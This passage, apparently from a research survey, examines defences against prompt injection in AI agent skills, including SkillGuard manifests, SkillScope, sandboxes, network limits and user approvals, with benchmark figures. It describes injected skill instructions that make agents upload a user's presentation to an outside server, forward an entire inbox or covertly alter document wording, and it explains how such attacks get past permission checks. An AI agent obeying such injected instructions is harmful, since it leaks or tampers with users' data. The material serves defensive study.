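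False alarms would also accumulate over a long task. If each check had a 5% false-alarm rate and errors were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless tool results would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each alarm stopped the agent, many tasks would go unfinished.

The 97% figure therefore applies to banking tasks and familiar styles of attack. The tests didn't include skills or an attacker who tried to evade the probe. The method requires access to the model's hidden states, so only the vendor can use it on a closed model.

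### Permissions for each skill

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs. A permission system applies this principle to skills without judging whether their text is malicious. The system depends on a list of the access each skill needs, but the skill format doesn't require authors to supply one. Li and colleagues argue that this makes isolation hard to assess, because nobody can tell whether a sandbox is strict enough for a skill whose author never declared what it needs.

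ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, each declared the operations they offered, and the model could call only those. Li and colleagues describe plugins as the only widely deployed extension system that restricted extensions to a list of operations reviewers could check. The format required programming skill and couldn't express a procedure with many steps, which limited its adoption. Agent skills removed those obstacles, but they also removed the binding list.

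Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to restore it in *SkillGuard*. Each skill has a manifest listing its permissions, such as reading files or posting data to the web. Before each tool call, a program determines which permissions the call requires and checks them against the manifest. For shell commands, a small agent first reads the command and any script it runs to work out what they would do.

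SkillGuard was tested on a version of the backup attack in a skill for Word documents. The backup script needs to post data to the web, but the manifest declares no such permission, so SkillGuard blocks the script regardless of how reasonable the instruction sounds or where in SKILL.md the attacker put it.

The wider test ran three agents on 50 SKILL-INJECT cases each. The table shows the percentage rates without and with SkillGuard. The task figures come from runs with context-dependent injections.

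| Agent and model | Context-dependent attacks | Obvious attacks | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78 → 54 | 56 → 36 | 92.9 → 92.9 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24 → 6 | 48 → 14 | 97.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4 → 2 | 6 → 4 | 70.7 → 70.7 |
| All three | 35.3 → 20.7 | 36.7 → 18.0 | 87.1 → 80.6 |

SkillGuard roughly halved the success of obvious attacks. Codex benefited most but also accounted for the whole loss in completed tasks. It lost about one task in five, which Pan and colleagues call slight. Each improvement for Claude Code comes from a single run, so it could be chance. The agents also used 24.7% more tokens on average with SkillGuard.

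#### Did the attackers adapt?

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard against SKILL-INJECT's existing attacks, which were not adapted to it. Two of the researchers wrote the manifests after inspecting the clean skills. In a marketplace, the skill's author would probably write the manifest, and a dishonest author could declare the permissions the attack needs. The declaration would be useful even then, because a user or reviewer might wonder why a skill for Word documents asks to post data to the web.

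The researchers call their results a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness because they automatically approved every request that a manifest declared, while a real user might refuse some. This is reasonable if the attacks stay the same, but SkillGuard could do worse against attackers who know how it works.

*APEX* (2026), another defence that acts just before the agent executes something, was also tested on skills from SKILL-INJECT. The test has 36 obvious injections at five positions each, for 180 cases. It leaves out context-dependent injections, like the backup line, and attacks that change the skill's description, which had made agents more likely to obey. A good result would therefore be little evidence that APEX stops either kind of attack.

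#### Permissions for each task

A fixed list gives a skill the same access for every request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, judge each action against the user's current task instead. For an action *a* and a request *p*, their definition is

OverPriv(*a*, *p*) = type(*a*) ∈ *T* and (not Auth(*a*, *p*) or Unnec(*a*, *p*))

*T* is a set of sensitive action types, such as sending data out or running commands. Auth is true if the request authorises the action. Unnec is true if the agent could complete the task without the action. An action exceeds its privileges if its type is in *T* and it is either unauthorised or unnecessary.

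For example, one real skill for tracking periods of focused work also sends its report to an outside Telegram account and collects the user's command history. A user who asks for a graph of the past week has authorised neither action, and the skill can produce the graph without them.

SkillScope tests suspicious actions in a skill by running it on generated tasks with and without those actions. It then rewrites the skill so that an excessive action runs only when the task calls for it. This reduced the number of excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agents still completed all the legitimate tasks in the test. SkillScope also found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills (9.6%). Most of these skills may not be malicious, since a careless author can cause the same problem.

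The backup line fails this standard because a user who asks for a new slide title hasn't authorised an upload, and the title can be changed without one. But a company's own backup instruction would also fail if only the user's request counted as authority, so the system would need to know the company's policy as well.

Permission is also of little use if the skill changes afterwards. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes ClosureBound, a system that checks, when the agent acts, that the skill and all its dependencies are still the versions that received permission.

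### Sandboxes and network limits

Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted by default, giving each one only the access it needs, and requiring authorisation for actions with outside effects. The table shows how each limit would affect the backup line if it worked as intended and were the only one in place.

| Limit | What somebody has to know | Effect on the upload | Harm that remains |
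|---|---|---|---|
| No network permission for the skill | Which actions the skill needs | Blocked | The agent can damage the presentation |
| Sandbox with an open network | Which files the task needs | The presentation still leaves | Loss of any data inside the sandbox |
| List of approved servers | Where data may go | Blocked, unless the server is on the list | Leaks through approved services |
| User approval for each transfer | Whether this transfer is legitimate | Depends on the user's answer | Approval out of habit |

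A sandbox limits what an attack can reach. If the sandbox contains only a copy of one presentation, the ransomware instruction in SKILL-INJECT can't encrypt the rest of the user's documents. The sandbox does little against the backup line, because the attacker wants the same file the agent has to edit.

A network limit covers that gap, as it did in Claude's web version. The limit has to apply to the agent's replies as well as its connections, because a link in a reply can also leak data.

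A list of approved servers doesn't control what the agent sends to them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. Limiting recipients would help, but an assistant that can email only people on a list can't answer a new customer.

### Asking the user

Asking the user to approve an upload can help, because the user often knows whether it is legitimate, but how much it helps depends on what the question says. In the October test of the backup attack, a general approval to run Python was enough to allow the upload. The user would have had a much better chance of noticing the attack if the question had named the file and the unfamiliar server.

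SkillGuard's approvals are narrower. A user can allow an action once, allow it for the session or refuse it. A session approval covers only one kind of action under the same conditions, so approving file edits doesn't approve an upload. But if the user lets an email skill contact outside services for the session, and the manifest doesn't limit which ones, the approval also covers the attacker's server.

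Narrower questions also mean more questions, and people who see many routine ones may start approving them without reading (approval fatigue). Pan and colleagues rated 52.8% of the permissions in a sample of marketplace skills as dangerous, the level at which SkillGuard is designed to ask the user. Their manifests average 7.4 permissions per skill. If a similar share of these is dangerous, one skill could trigger about four questions in a session, nearly all about legitimate actions.

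An administrator can reduce the number of questions by approving known destinations in advance, so that the program asks only about new ones. The backup line would then prompt a rare and specific question, unless the company had already approved the server. Skipping the question is correct if the server really is the company's own.

### Harm through permitted actions

Pan and colleagues found that the attacks that got past SkillGuard used permissions the skill already had. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address for "monitoring". The skill's manifest allowed this because the skill is meant to send email. A limit on recipients or the number of messages might have stopped it.

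In another attack, the agent was told to replace politically sensitive words in a Word document. The agent only had to read and write the file the user had asked it to edit, so a sandbox or a network limit would not have stopped it. A user asked to approve the edit would probably have agreed, unless the program showed the changed words. A user who kept an earlier version of the document could compare the two to find the changes, then undo them.
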